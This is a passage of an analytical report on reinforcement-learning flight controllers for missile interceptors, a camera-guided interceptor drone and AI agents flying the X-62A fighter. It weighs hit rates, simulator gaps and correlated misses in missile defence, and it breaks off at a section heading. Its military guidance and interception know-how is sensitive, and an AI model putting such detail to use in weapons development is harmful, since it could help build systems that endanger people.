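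The learned controller's worst score in this table, 63 per cent, came against a weaving rhythm that training covered. Its average hit rate against the full range of weaving targets was 95 per cent, which obscures its poor result at that rhythm. Another rhythm, far outside the training range, gave all three controllers 100 per cent, presumably because it barely moved the target off its path. The difficulty of a condition therefore depends on more than whether training covered it. Measuring the effect of unfamiliarity requires comparing the learned controller's change in performance with that of a controller that didn't learn from the training conditions. The conventional autopilot is an imperfect candidate, since Gaudet tuned it in the same simulator, but it has only a few settings that tuning could fit to those conditions.

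In the test with altered starting conditions, the target's angle above the interceptor came from a range that didn't overlap with the training range. Both vehicles' speeds came from ranges twice as wide as in training and the starting distance from one three times as wide, while the altitudes stayed within the training range. The learned controller's hit rate fell by 3 points, while the conventional autopilot and the hybrid each gained 3 points, so the new conditions may have been slightly easier. If they were, unfamiliarity lowered the learned controller's hit rate by about 6 points, which is still a good result for such a large change in geometry.

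Both unfamiliar manoeuvres are variants of the weave used in training. When the weave's rhythm changed during the engagement, the learned controller's hit rate was no lower than with the altered start alone, while the conventional autopilot's fell by 15 points. This is the paper's best evidence that a learned controller can handle a manoeuvre absent from its training. With abrupt reversals, the learned controller's hit rate fell by 22 points and the conventional autopilot's by 31. Gaudet concludes that the learned controller generalises well to both starting conditions and manoeuvres outside training. That conclusion is fair as a comparison with the conventional autopilot but generous as a statement about reliability, because the abrupt reversals raised the learned controller's misses from 8 to 30 in every 100 engagements.

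The aerodynamic test is less favourable to learning than the scores suggest. The learned controller had trained on the full 40 per cent variation in forces, although the test shifted the point where those forces act slightly further than training had. The conventional autopilot and the hybrid had been prepared for only a quarter of that variation, yet all three lost between 10 and 11 points. The learned controller, however, exceeded the missile's load limit in only 0.8 per cent of engagements, compared with 3.4 per cent for the conventional autopilot.

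Under training conditions, the learned adjustments raised the hybrid's hit rate 10 percentage points above the plain autopilot's. The gain shrank to 1 point when the target's acceleration was doubled, and against the weave with a changing rhythm the hybrid did 4 points worse than the plain autopilot. Much of what its policy had learned seems to have been useful only for the training manoeuvres, as in the 2019 study of angle-only interception.

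The hybrid kept a classical structure and did worse than the controller that discarded it, whereas the policy tested by He and colleagues did better when it kept a classical formula. Keeping the classical part may limit how badly a policy can behave, and Gaudet argues that it would make flight certification easier, but it doesn't guarantee that the learned part will help in new conditions. The hybrid's adjustments sometimes reached their permitted limit, which Gaudet takes as a hint that more tuning might have improved it.

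### Brittleness without learning

These results are evidence that brittleness is not unique to neural networks. The conventional autopilot hit 98 per cent of targets that held a steady evasive turn and 24 per cent of those weaving at one particular rhythm, while the learned controller hit 99 and 88 per cent. If a hit rate that depends on conditions is a reason to reject the learned controller, it is a stronger reason to reject the conventional autopilot.

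The learned controller's weak conditions may be harder to predict, however. Gaudet cites an existing derivation of the weaving rhythm at which the miss distance peaks. That rhythm depends on how quickly the missile responds to commands, so an engineer can predict roughly where a conventional system will have trouble and test there. The learned controller had a different worst rhythm from the conventional autopilot, and Gaudet suggests that it may be changing its response during the flight. If so, a calculation based on one fixed response time may give the wrong rhythm, and engineers would have to search for the weakness in simulated engagements, which can make a controller harder to vouch for even if its hit rate is higher everywhere.

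The reasons for the learned controller's lead are also uncertain. Gaudet attributes it mainly to a quicker response and to training on many aerodynamic models. Recorded step responses show that the learned controller did reach a commanded acceleration sooner, which supports the first explanation, but no experiment tests the two separately. The distinction matters for new conditions because a quicker response should help against almost any manoeuvring target, while any benefit from varied training should fade as conditions move away from those in training.

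### What tests in the training simulator cannot reveal

All the novel cases used new settings in the same simulator the policies had trained in. A steeper approach or a new weave changes only the numbers that go into the equations of motion. If the simulator omits an effect, every test omits it too, so 5,000 engagements give no more information about it than one.

Gaudet says adaptive control is needed because heat and pressure deform a hypersonic missile's body and fins during flight, so that its aerodynamics drift away from what the designers assumed. The simulator omits this drift. It draws an aerodynamic error at random at the start of each engagement and then keeps it fixed. The tests therefore show how the controllers cope with a missile that differs from its design, but not with one that keeps changing in flight. The flexing-body test from 2021 gives some reason for optimism about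 such changes, but it involved a different missile and a different learned system.

The conventional autopilot has the same problem because its settings came from the same simulator, so its score under the omitted effect is also unknown. I expect the problem to affect the learned controller more, because a network with many adjustable weights can fit a simulator's peculiarities more closely than an autopilot with a handful of settings. The learned controller's lead therefore seems more likely to shrink than to grow on a real missile.

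The simulator also made the task easier by giving the guidance law the true velocity of the target relative to the missile. Proportional navigation needs this velocity, which a real missile has to estimate with its filter. Gaudet acknowledges the simplification, made because estimating the velocity has a large effect on performance and would have blurred the comparison between controllers.

Gaudet, Durant and Furfaro (2026) report the size of that effect in a companion paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Target Jerk Estimation in Interceptor Homing Phase*. They used the fully learned flight controller throughout and varied the source of the velocity.

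| Source of relative velocity | Hit rate against weaving and jinking targets |
|---|---|
| True value | 91 per cent |
| Filter assisted by a learned policy | 62 per cent |
| Conventional filter that blends seven models of the target's motion | 47 per cent |
| Standard filter with one model | 40 per cent |

The companion paper's starting angles, sensor noise and mix of manoeuvres differ from the main paper's, so its 62 per cent hit rate is not a corrected version of the main paper's 95 per cent. In a direct comparison within the companion paper, replacing the true velocity with the best available estimate lowered the hit rate by 29 percentage points. That drop is larger than the one caused by either unfamiliar manoeuvre when the main paper tested how well the learned controller generalised.

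The companion paper also reports a case where the simplest conventional method did best. The learned policy in the filter was trained on weaving and jinking targets. Against a target that held a steady evasive turn, the standard filter reached 83 per cent and the learned one 72 per cent. A steady turn suits the standard filter, which assumes that the target's acceleration hardly changes from one moment to the next. On the two other manoeuvres missing from training, the learned filter led by at least 15 points. Gaudet and colleagues conclude that their policy generalises well. They think adding steady turns to its training would probably help, though it might lower performance against harder targets. This fix is plausible, but it can only be applied to manoeuvres that someone has thought to test.

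### How many interceptors one is worth

Gaudet translates the hit rates into an "interceptor ratio", the number of missiles with a conventional or hybrid controller needed to match one with the learned controller. Suppose that a single conventional interceptor misses with probability m₂. If misses are independent, n of them all miss with probability m₂ⁿ. Setting this equal to m₁, the learned interceptor's probability of a miss, and solving for n gives

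interceptor ratio = log m₁ ÷ log m₂

With nominal distortion and the training mix of manoeuvres, m₁ is 0.05 and m₂ is 0.30, so the ratio is 2.5. Two conventional interceptors would both miss 9 per cent of the time, and three would all miss 2.7 per cent, so it would take three to do better than one learned interceptor, which misses 5 per cent. The ratio rises to 4.7 against weaving targets.

The weak step is the multiplication. It assumes that one interceptor's miss makes another's no more likely, yet interceptors fired at the same target face the same manoeuvre. The hit rates for each kind of manoeuvre show how much this matters. The conventional autopilot missed 2 per cent of targets in a steady turn, 53 per cent of weaving ones and 34 per cent of jinking ones. If each kind makes up a third of engagements and the two misses are otherwise independent, the chance that two conventional interceptors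 both miss is

(0.02² + 0.53² + 0.34²) ÷ 3 = 0.13

or 13 per cent instead of 9. Three would all miss 6.3 per cent of the time instead of 2.7, so it would now take four to do better than one learned interceptor. In this comparison, assuming independence makes the learned controller look less valuable than it is. But the same correction applies when the defender fires two learned interceptors, whose joint misses rise by about half, from 0.28 to 0.42 per cent.

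Claims about real missile defences have relied on the same multiplication. Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) calculates that four independent interceptors per target would be about 97.5 per cent effective even if each had only a 60 per cent chance of success. It adds that a significant chance of all the interceptors failing for the same reason would limit effectiveness, however many the defender fired.

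### Two shots with the same weakness

The effect becomes much larger when a policy is very good in familiar conditions and poor in novel ones. The hypothetical policy described earlier hits 99 per cent of the time in familiar conditions and 27 per cent in novel ones, the second figure being the hit rate measured at ten times the nominal distortion. If 5 per cent of engagements are novel, a single shot misses 4.6 per cent of the time.

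Independence predicts that two shots both miss in 0.046², or 0.21 per cent. But both shots at a given target meet the same conditions. If the misses are independent once those conditions are fixed, the true figure is

0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.73² = 2.7 per cent,

about 13 times higher. Further shots widen the gap.

| Shots at each target | All miss, if independent | All miss, with shared conditions |
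|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 per cent | 4.6 per cent |
| 2 | 0.21 per cent | 2.7 per cent |
| 3 | 0.01 per cent | 1.9 per cent |
| 4 | 0.0004 per cent | 1.4 per cent |

Nearly all the joint misses come from the 5 per cent of engagements that are novel. In familiar conditions the second shot works almost perfectly, but there was little left for it to do. The general rule is

chance that both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across conditions

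In the example, the first term is 0.21 per cent and the second is 2.46 per cent. A controller that missed 4.6 per cent of the time in every condition would have the same average hit rate but no variance, so if the defender fired twice, both shots would miss in only 0.21 per cent of engagements. Two controllers with the same average hit rate can therefore differ 13-fold in how often both shots miss, and reporting only the average hides this difference.

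Even the joint miss rate of 2.7 per cent may be optimistic, because it assumes that each shot in novel conditions has an independent 27 per cent chance of hitting. The policy could instead always hit in 27 per cent of novel engagements and always miss in the rest, in which case a second shot would add nothing in those conditions and the joint miss rate would be about 3.7 per cent. Copies of a policy have the same weights and would issue the same command after the same history of readings. But real interceptors would approach from slightly different positions with different sensor noise, so the true rate probably lies between the two figures. Measuring it would require simulations that fire several interceptors at the same target, which the paper doesn't report.

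Models of missile defence can treat shared failures separately. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, writes the chance of destroying a target as

(1 − chance of a common-mode failure) × chance of a kill if there is none

where a common-mode failure is one that affects every shot at the target. The examples include a failure to track the target and a command system that never passes the tracking data on. More interceptors raise only the second factor. If a common-mode failure occurs in 5 per cent of engagements, the defence can't exceed 95 per cent however many missiles it fires. A weakness in a policy that every interceptor carries would work in the same way, except that it may lower the odds of each shot without reducing them to zero.

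Shots can also depend on one another directly. Wilkening notes that a first shot may knock the target off course without destroying it, which changes the odds for the next. Appendix 8 of the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016) adds that debris or thruster signals from one interceptor may confuse another's sensors. Extra interceptors can still help when their chances are not independent. In the example above, the second shot cuts misses from 4.6 to 2.7 per cent, although they would fall much further if the shots were independent. The organisation's *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* therefore goes too far in stating that extra interceptors raise the probability of interception only if their chances are independent.

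Using separately developed designs doesn't ensure that their failures will be independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a task. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports a comparable result for AI software agents. Two agents running on the same model both failed on 36.3 per cent of missions, compared with the 14.6 per cent expected under independence. Some of that overlap may come from one agent passing faulty work to the other. But even when agents built on different companies' models worked in parallel, the odds of one failing were about 18 times higher if the other had failed.

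In the interceptor simulations, a learned controller paired with a conventional one would do worse than two learned controllers. Against the training mix of manoeuvres, the hit rates for each kind imply that both members of the mixed pair would miss in about 2 per cent of engagements, compared with 0.42 per cent for two learned controllers. At ten times the nominal distortion, both would miss in 65 per cent of engagements, compared with 53 per cent for two learned controllers. A second design helps only if it does well where the first does badly, and the conventional autopilot didn't beat the learned controller in any condition tested. Both also take their commands from the same guidance law, so a different controller can't remove an error already in the command.

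## A learned interceptor drone taken from simulation to real flight

The Arizona controllers were tested only in the simulator that trained them, so the tests couldn't expose effects that the simulator lacked. Flight tests can, and *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) reports three series of them, using a policy trained in simulation to steer a small fixed-wing drone towards other aircraft with one camera. The drone scored 4 hits in 8 attempts against a moving virtual target, and the researchers count 3 successes in 6 against a real aircraft. These are too few attempts to establish a hit rate. The failures are more useful because about half have a known or suspected cause, and each of those causes lies in the information that reached the policy.

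### From camera image to rudder

In each camera image, detection software draws a box around anything it classifies as a drone. The box's position gives the target's direction, and its width gives the distance, assuming a wingspan of about 1.7 metres. If the software briefly outlines only the fuselage and the box shrinks to half its width, the estimated distance doubles. A filter combines successive boxes into an estimate of the target's position and velocity, and extrapolates from its last estimate when the software loses the target.

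The policy receives these estimates, their uncertainty and the drone's own motion, and sets the throttle and control surfaces directly. Like Gaudet and Furfaro's 2021 system, it replaces both the guidance law and the autopilot.

A company that helped fund the study supplied the detection software. The researchers had no measured error rates for it, so they trained the policy with as much simulated camera noise as they could. Other flight experiments have avoided this problem. For *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) flew learned interceptor drones in an indoor arena and left out target detection.

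### Hit rates in simulation

Van Hamersveld and colleagues compared the policy with two classical rules, proportional navigation and pure pursuit, the second of which keeps the nose pointed at the target. All three used the same detections and filter. A hit meant coming within 3 metres of the target.

Training moved through stages of increasing difficulty. At the easiest stage, the target was close and almost stationary, with little noise and no strong wind. All three controllers were nearly perfect there, so their results barely differed, as in Gaudet's ideal conditions. All three lost accuracy as the stages got harder, but the policy lost the least. In the hardest stages, the classical rules needed a perfect camera with a very wide view to match the policy's results with a noisy camera.

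The researchers also varied one condition at a time in a stage of medium difficulty, with 144 engagements per setting. In a sample of that size, chance can shift a hit rate by up to about 8 percentage points.

| Condition | Learned policy | Pure pursuit | Proportional navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach at 45 degrees | 47.2 per cent | 29.2 per cent | Slightly above the policy |
| Head-on approach | 57.6 per cent | 34.0 per cent | About level with the policy |
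| Straight-flying target at 20 m/s | 70.2 per cent | 91.8 per cent | Above the policy |
| Strongly accelerating target | 78 per cent | 62 per cent | 54 per cent |

The policy hit 83.3 per cent of the time in a tail chase, 36 points more than in the 45-degree approach. Training had consisted mainly of tail chases, but unfamiliarity probably accounts for only part of the decline, because these approaches were also hard for the classical rules, which involve no training. Pure pursuit scored poorly because a drone that always points at an oncoming target tends to fly past it, and then often turns round too slowly to find it again. Proportional navigation did as well as the policy or slightly better.

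The fast target is better evidence of a training gap. Pure pursuit improved as targets got faster, because a fast target draws it into a tail chase with a low closing speed, which leaves more time for corrections. Fast targets were therefore easy for a suitable controller, yet the policy trailed by more than 21 points. Some of its failures were timeouts, in which the engagement ended before the drone caught up, but the classical rules timed out less often with the same simulated aircraft. Van Hamersveld and colleagues note that 20 metres per second lies partly outside the training distribution. They give the training limit as 12 metres per second along each axis, or about 17 in level flight with both horizontal axes at the limit, but their list of training stages gives a limit of only 10 per axis.

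The policy didn't always do worse outside its training range. It trained against targets that accelerated only gently, but it still beat both classical rules against targets that accelerated several times as hard. Strong wind barely affected it. In the same wind, proportional navigation's hit rate fell from 81 to 73 per cent by one account in the paper, and to below 60 per cent by another. Long gaps in detection reduced the hit rates of all three methods, but the policy's remained the highest.

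The comparison is a little unfair to proportional navigation. A missile's seeker can usually swivel to keep the target in view, but this drone's camera was fixed to the airframe, so steering ahead of the target, as proportional navigation does, can move the target out of view. The textbook formula also multiplies by the closing speed, which the camera measured too poorly to use, so the researchers substituted the drone's own speed. They also tuned the classical autopilot by hand.

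Changing one condition at a time also overstates every controller's performance, since bad conditions can occur together. In a further set of simulations, which started from the hardest stage the policy had reached in training, its hit rate fell from 78 to 56 per cent against strongly accelerating targets and from 82 to 60 per cent with a long starting distance. The true drop may be larger, because this second set used an earlier version of the simulator in which the policy generally did better.

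### A simulator with a mistake in it

That earlier version contained a programming error that mixed up two frames of reference and made turning about twice as hard for the simulated aircraft as for a real one. The policy learned to fly with this error. Van Hamersveld and colleagues found it only after the flight tests and kept the policy so that its results stayed comparable. The hit rates in the table come from the corrected simulator, where the policy did slightly worse than in the faulty one.

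The paper takes this as a sign of robustness, and it is a good one, because nobody designed the test to be passed. However, the error was in a forgiving direction, since the real drone turned more easily than the simulated one and so had control to spare. A drone that turned half as well as the simulated one would be a harder test.

Domain randomisation probably explains this tolerance, since the researchers varied the simulated aircraft's properties widely during training. *Beyond Proportional Navigation* (Capelle, 2025), a Delft master's thesis whose simulator they adapted, isolated the effect for small racing quadcopters. A policy trained without randomisation hit its target 99.4 per cent of the time on the drone it was trained on and 38.4 per cent on a larger one with different dynamics. When training varied the drone's properties by up to 30 per cent, the hit rates were 100 and 99.6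 per cent. The randomised policy flew more cautiously, taking 2.6 seconds per interception on average instead of 2.2.

These results came from simulations with perfect information about the target. Even in the thesis's more realistic tests, Capelle assumed that the software would always detect a target in view, and he did not fly a real drone. The thesis is strong evidence that randomisation can protect a policy against vehicle shift, but it doesn't show how a policy would perform with a real camera.

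### Flights against virtual targets

The first flights, at Valkenburg in the Netherlands, went poorly, and either the policy or the detection software could have caused a failed attempt. To distinguish between these causes, the researchers replaced the real target with a simulated one. Software calculated where an aircraft at chosen coordinates would appear in the camera image and passed the resulting bounding box to the filter. The drone, the air and the controls were still real, but missed detections and false targets could not occur.

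Video of six runs at a stationary virtual target shows the drone passing through it in five. In two of those five, the pilot switched to ordinary stabilised flight just before the target, and the drone continued through it without input from him or the policy. In the other run, the drone turned away about 70 metres short. Five successes in six runs give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 44 to 97 per cent for the underlying success rate.

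The moving virtual target flew a fixed oval course at 8 metres per second. Of eight attempts, four came within 3 metres of the target, including one within 30 centimetres. Two missed, by 5.6 and 7.3 metres, and the researchers aborted the other two when the drone steered away. With four hits in eight attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the hit rate is about 22 to 78 per cent.

Van Hamersveld and colleagues conclude that the direction of approach doesn't necessarily matter in real flight, since the drone scored hits from the side and from nearly head-on. But of the three runs that started head-on or nearly head-on, one was a hit and the other two were the only misses. Three runs prove little, but they fit the weakness seen in simulation at least as well as they fit the conclusion. Because the real flights mixed different approaches, their hit rate of 4 in 8 also doesn't contradict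 the 83.3 per cent that the policy scored in simulated tail chases.

### Flights against a real aircraft

In the last series, a second drone flew a rectangular course while its pilot steered evasively. An operator aimed the interceptor by hand and switched the policy on once the camera feed showed a detection. The policy couldn't find a target by itself, so the six engagements don't measure how often an operator would succeed in getting that detection.

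Three of the six runs succeeded, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 19 to 81 per cent for the success rate. "Success" had a different meaning here than in the simulations. The pilots took over at close range to prevent a collision, so the policy didn't fly the final moments. The target's flight log became corrupted 17 seconds after launch, so the exact distances are unknown. Estimates from still video images put the target 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres away, and the filter's last readings were 3, 4 and 6 metres. The drone probably came closer than the images show, especially in the two runs where it passed underneath the target, but the evidence doesn't confirm that all three would have counted as hits under the 3-metre standard.

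The flights do show that the policy can cope with a real, imperfect camera. In one successful flight, the detection software lost the target for at least 1.7 seconds, and the estimated distance jumped from 12 metres to 54 before falling to 4. In another, the drone banked to 130 degrees, well past vertical, and kept the target in view. Because the policy was trained in a faulty simulator, these successes required some tolerance for new conditions.

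No flights used the classical guidance rules, so the flight results can't show whether learning helped. The study concludes that performance in flight was comparable with performance in simulation. That is possible, but the intervals are wide enough to be compatible with a considerable decline.

### Tracing the failures

| Flights | What happened | Cause | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
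| Early tests | Poor results | Data arriving too slowly, among other problems | Researchers' judgement, no controlled comparison |
| Stationary virtual target, 1 of 6 | Drone turned away | Possibly a bad estimate of the target's position | Inferred, with no log of the estimate |
| Moving virtual target, 2 of 8 | Drone steered away | Probably a distance estimate far outside the training range | Inferred from the drone's behaviour |
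| Moving virtual target, 2 of 8 | Near misses | None given | Both approaches were head-on or nearly so |
| Real aircraft, 1 of 6 | Drone chased something else | Detection of a bird or another aircraft | Video |
| Real aircraft, 2 of 6 | No interception | None given | None |

Two observations make the suspicion about distance estimates plausible. In simulation, the policy cut the throttle when it had lost the target for some time, and the drone did the same in all three runs where it turned away. When simulated engagements began at long range, the filter sometimes produced distances far beyond any in training, after which the policy behaved erratically and in a few cases lost control of the aircraft. Neither observation explains why the filter would have failed against virtual targets, whose boxes were calculated and had no gaps in detection.

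A separate experiment confirms that the distance estimate directly influences the controls. In simulation and in flight, the policy swung the rudder back and forth, enough to make the drone yaw visibly in level flight, and the swings shrank as the target came closer. When the researchers supplied false distances, the size of the swings followed the false value instead of the real one. They considered several purposes for the swings, such as measuring distance from two angles or slowing the drone, and ruled them out one after another. Replacing the learned rudder commands with a conventional damper hardly affected the hit rate.

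In this study, both classical rules steer by the target's direction and the drone's own speed, and neither uses the distance to the target. A large distance error would therefore not affect them if the direction were correct, but it can put the policy in a situation that training never covered. Extra inputs probably helped the policy in familiar conditions, but each one is another quantity that can leave its training range.

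The researchers removed one such input, the time since the start of the engagement, which Capelle had included in an earlier version of the policy to help the network relate events in time. Simulated engagements always ended within a time limit. In flight, however, the controller ran continuously while a pilot switched its authority on and off, so the clock soon passed every value seen in training and the policy became unpredictable. According to van Hamersveld and colleagues, the input contributed nothing useful, and the danger had not appeared in simulated tests because every simulated clock started at zero.

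### Data that arrive too slowly

Another timing problem was that the policy had trained on 40 to 50 updates per second, but the onboard software delivered only 10 to 20 in early flights. A drone flying at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres between updates at 10 updates per second, compared with 60 centimetres at 50. Three metres is also the largest miss distance that counts as a hit. The researchers call matching the two rates one of their key insights, though they don't report how much it improved the hit rate.

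This kind of error is easy to overlook in a simulator. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that many simulators pause the simulated world until the policy returns its next action, so the action seems to take effect at once. A physical robot keeps moving while its computer works, so each command is based on an old measurement. Late or irregular updates can make control erratic. A review, *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), also lists mismatched control frequencies among the reasons a policy may become unstable on a real robot.

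Van Hamersveld and colleagues had simulated a detection delay and varied the update rate during training, but only within a narrow band, and the real rate was at most half the band's lower limit. Real flight therefore required extrapolation in the update rate, which is not a property of the aircraft or the target and would probably be missing from a list of flight conditions.

### A bird or another aircraft

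In the first engagement with a real target, the interceptor chased the wrong object. Before the operators switched the policy on, the detection software had picked out a bird or another aircraft, and the operators, who were checking the camera feed, also mistook it for the target drone.

The interceptor flew normally. Six seconds into the engagement, the software had detected nothing for 3.7 seconds, but the drone kept following the path that the filter predicted. Training with long detection gaps had taught the policy to persist, which the researchers see as a strength because it can help to recover a real target, as it apparently did in the successful run with the 1.7-second gap. In this run, the same behaviour kept the interceptor on course towards something that wasn't its target.

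In training, the simulated camera's detections could be noisy, late or missing, but they were always of the real target. The policy was therefore never trained to respond to a false target, and randomising the existing noise further wouldn't have changed that. The software gives each detection a confidence score, but the filter used it only to reject the lowest-scoring detections, and the policy never received it.

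Proportional navigation and pure pursuit rely on the same detections and would have steered towards the same object, so this failure isn't specific to learning. However, people might expect a policy that performs several functions at once to check its target too, and this one did not. For an armed interceptor, hitting the wrong target could be worse than missing, and the study mentions civilian aircraft among the objects that the software might confuse with a drone.

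How often this would happen in use is unknown. One case in six engagements is compatible with a rate between 3 and 56 per cent, and the true rate would depend on the local birds, air traffic and background. This rate is q in the earlier formula, the share of novel engagements, and simulations with a single target cannot estimate it. A run-time monitor might have caught this error, or the wild distance estimates, depending on what it checked.

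### After the drone has passed the target

Every training engagement ended with a hit, a miss or some other failure, so training never covered what happens after the drone flies through a target. In three of the test runs with stationary virtual targets, the policy was still in control after the drone had done so, and each time the drone manoeuvred aggressively to bring the target back into view.

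That was a reasonable extension of what the policy had learned, since training had rewarded it for keeping the target in view, but nobody had chosen or tested the behaviour. It would rarely matter for a weapon that explodes on arrival, but it matters a good deal after a near miss or in a test with a second aircraft a few metres away. It also shows that the end of a simulated episode is a boundary of the training distribution.

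### One policy out of more than 120

Van Hamersveld and colleagues trained more than 120 policies, with varying success in simulation, but discuss only the one that intercepted targets in flight. Reporting one policy is fair in a study of whether transfer from simulation to flight is possible, since one success shows that it is, but it is a poor basis for estimating how reliable the method is.

Suppose ten policies each have a true hit rate of 50 per cent and each flies six times. Any one of them has an 11 per cent chance of scoring at least five hits, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 69 per cent. Anyone who saw only the winner's flights would overestimate its hit rate. The study doesn't report how many of the 120 flew, so the size of this effect is unknown.

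The way the researchers chose the policy mostly affects how far the result of 5 passes in 6 can be trusted. They stopped developing other policies once one had hit stationary virtual targets, then flew that policy against moving and real ones. Because those later engagements played no part in the choice, their results of 4 in 8 and 3 in 6 are more trustworthy, though worse.

The published policy's success doesn't show what share of the other policies would also have transferred. If most of them would have, a developer could retrain the policy for a new airframe with some confidence. If the published policy was a rare success, every retrained version would need its own flight tests, including one trained in the corrected simulator. The researchers didn't fly such a version, so the effect of correcting a known simulator error remains untested in flight.

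## AI agents flying the X-62A fighter

The strongest public evidence that learned control can transfer from a simulator to a full-size aircraft comes from the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 flown by the US Air Force Test Pilot School. AI agents have flown it in mock dogfights against a crewed fighter, in evasive manoeuvres against simulated missiles and in intercepts of a jet trainer, using an infrared sensor to track the trainer. The X-62A is far larger and faster than the drone that van Hamersveld and colleagues flew, but the Air Force and its contractors have published much less about their results than van Hamersveld and colleagues have.

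The Air Force calls the software that flies the aircraft an "agent". An agent trained by reinforcement learning is a policy, as this report has used the term so far, but the Air Force and its contractors don't always name the training method. The information agents had about their opponents also differed greatly between tests.

| Tests | Opponent | Source of the agent's information | Published result |
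|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated dogfights, 2020 | F-16 pilot in a simulator | Exact data from the simulator | 5 wins in 5 |
| Live dogfights, September 2023 | Crewed F-16 | Data exchanged with the F-16 | No takeovers by the safety pilots, wins withheld |
| Have Remy, autumn 2025 | Simulated missile | Simulated warning | More than 100 test points, no survival rate |
| Have Heat, April 2026 | Crewed T-38 trainer | Infrared sensor on the X-62A | 27 intercepts, number of attempts not given |

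### Perfect information in the 2020 dogfights

The US defence research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition between AI agents flying simulated F-16s. The organisers, DeMay, White and colleagues, wrote in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022) that they aimed to explore whether agents could effectively learn basic fighter manoeuvres. In the final, on 20 August 2020, an agent built by the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted the event. Heron had trained it by deep reinforcement learning on at least 4 billion examples, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. Nine months before the final, the competing agents had struggled just to fly the aircraft.

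The simulator gave the agents their opponent's position, velocity and attitude without sensor noise, as Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) explain in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. The human pilot had to find the agent by eye in a low-resolution virtual-reality headset, as The Decoder points out. Instead of firing simulated bullets, a fighter did damage by keeping its nose pointed almost exactly at its opponent within a set range, which suits software that receives exact coordinates 50 times a second.

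Pope and colleagues' agent finished second in the competition and beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. Two teams' agents therefore had perfect records against expert pilots, probably in part because the set-up favoured software. Five wins in five are also consistent with a true loss rate of up to 45 per cent. The trials showed that reinforcement learning can produce skilled manoeuvring in a detailed flight simulator, but they couldn't show whether it would work with real sensors or on a real airframe.

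### Dogfights in a real aircraft

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme moved agents from simulated F-16s to the X-62A. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, they flew it 12 times in December 2022 against simulated opponents. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), programme manager Ryan Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he considered normal. He did not specify the differences, so outsiders cannot tell whether they came from the aircraft, the timing or the agents' inputs.

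The X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16 for two weeks in September 2023, starting some engagements at a disadvantage. Two pilots aboard the X-62A switched between agents and never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Officials declined to say how often the agents won. Hefron said the purpose was to demonstrate safe testing.

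The agents learned from billions of simulations that rewarded them for doing the right thing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, a description that matches reinforcement learning. The early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and the developers added one before the live flights. Without it, an agent could score well in simulation with manoeuvres that would break a real aircraft.

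These agents didn't have to find their opponent, so they avoided the detection problem that sent the interceptor drone after a bird or another aircraft. According to TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'*, the two aircraft exchanged data throughout the dogfight. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, an Air Force spokesman said instead that human operators locked onto the targets while the AI flew.

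*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a module on the X-62A that converts steering commands from software into lower-level commands for the actuators, and DARPA credits the same module with making the aircraft suitable for its agents. The agents therefore replaced the pilot and left the conventional flight controls in place. This should make transfer from simulation easier than it was for the drone's policy, which set the control surfaces directly.

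Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software between December 2022 and September 2023, when the X-62A made 21 flights. Such rapid changes are useful in development, but they mean the flights weren't repeated trials of one system, and a success by one version is weak evidence about the next.

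Shield AI acquired Heron Systems in 2021. Its co-founder Brandon Tseng said in an interview quoted in TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* that the company's fighter agent wins 99.9 per cent of engagements. He did not specify the opponents or conditions in the quoted remarks. It takes about 3,000 engagements without a loss to support a loss rate of 0.1 per cent, far more than two weeks of live dogfights could supply, so the figure almost certainly comes from simulation.

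### What safety pilots can and can't do

An unproven agent can fly a crewed aircraft because safety pilots can disengage the AI without relying on its software and fly the aircraft themselves. According to Kohler, the safety pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

A pilot may still have too little time to react. The two fighters came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, which seems likely for a nose-to-nose pass, they would have covered that distance in 1.1 seconds. The X-62A therefore also has automatic limits, which TWZ calls "safety trips", that help it avoid collisions and stay within an approved range of flight.

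Engineers have tested other automatic limits on the same aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports success at all 14 test points in September 2024, including those where the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human flew those tests, so they don't show how the limits would interact with a learned agent. In April 2026, the Air Force tested enhanced safety rules in a project called Have Holidays, which also put a third-party agent on the aircraft. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* gives no detailed results.

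The absence of takeovers is a good safety result for those flights, but it is little evidence of how well the agents fought, because an agent can lose a dogfight without alarming the crew. Safety precautions also affect which conditions the agents meet. The crews began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to offensive ones as their confidence grew. This order is sensible, but it means testers reach the most dangerous conditions last, if at all.

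### Evading simulated missiles

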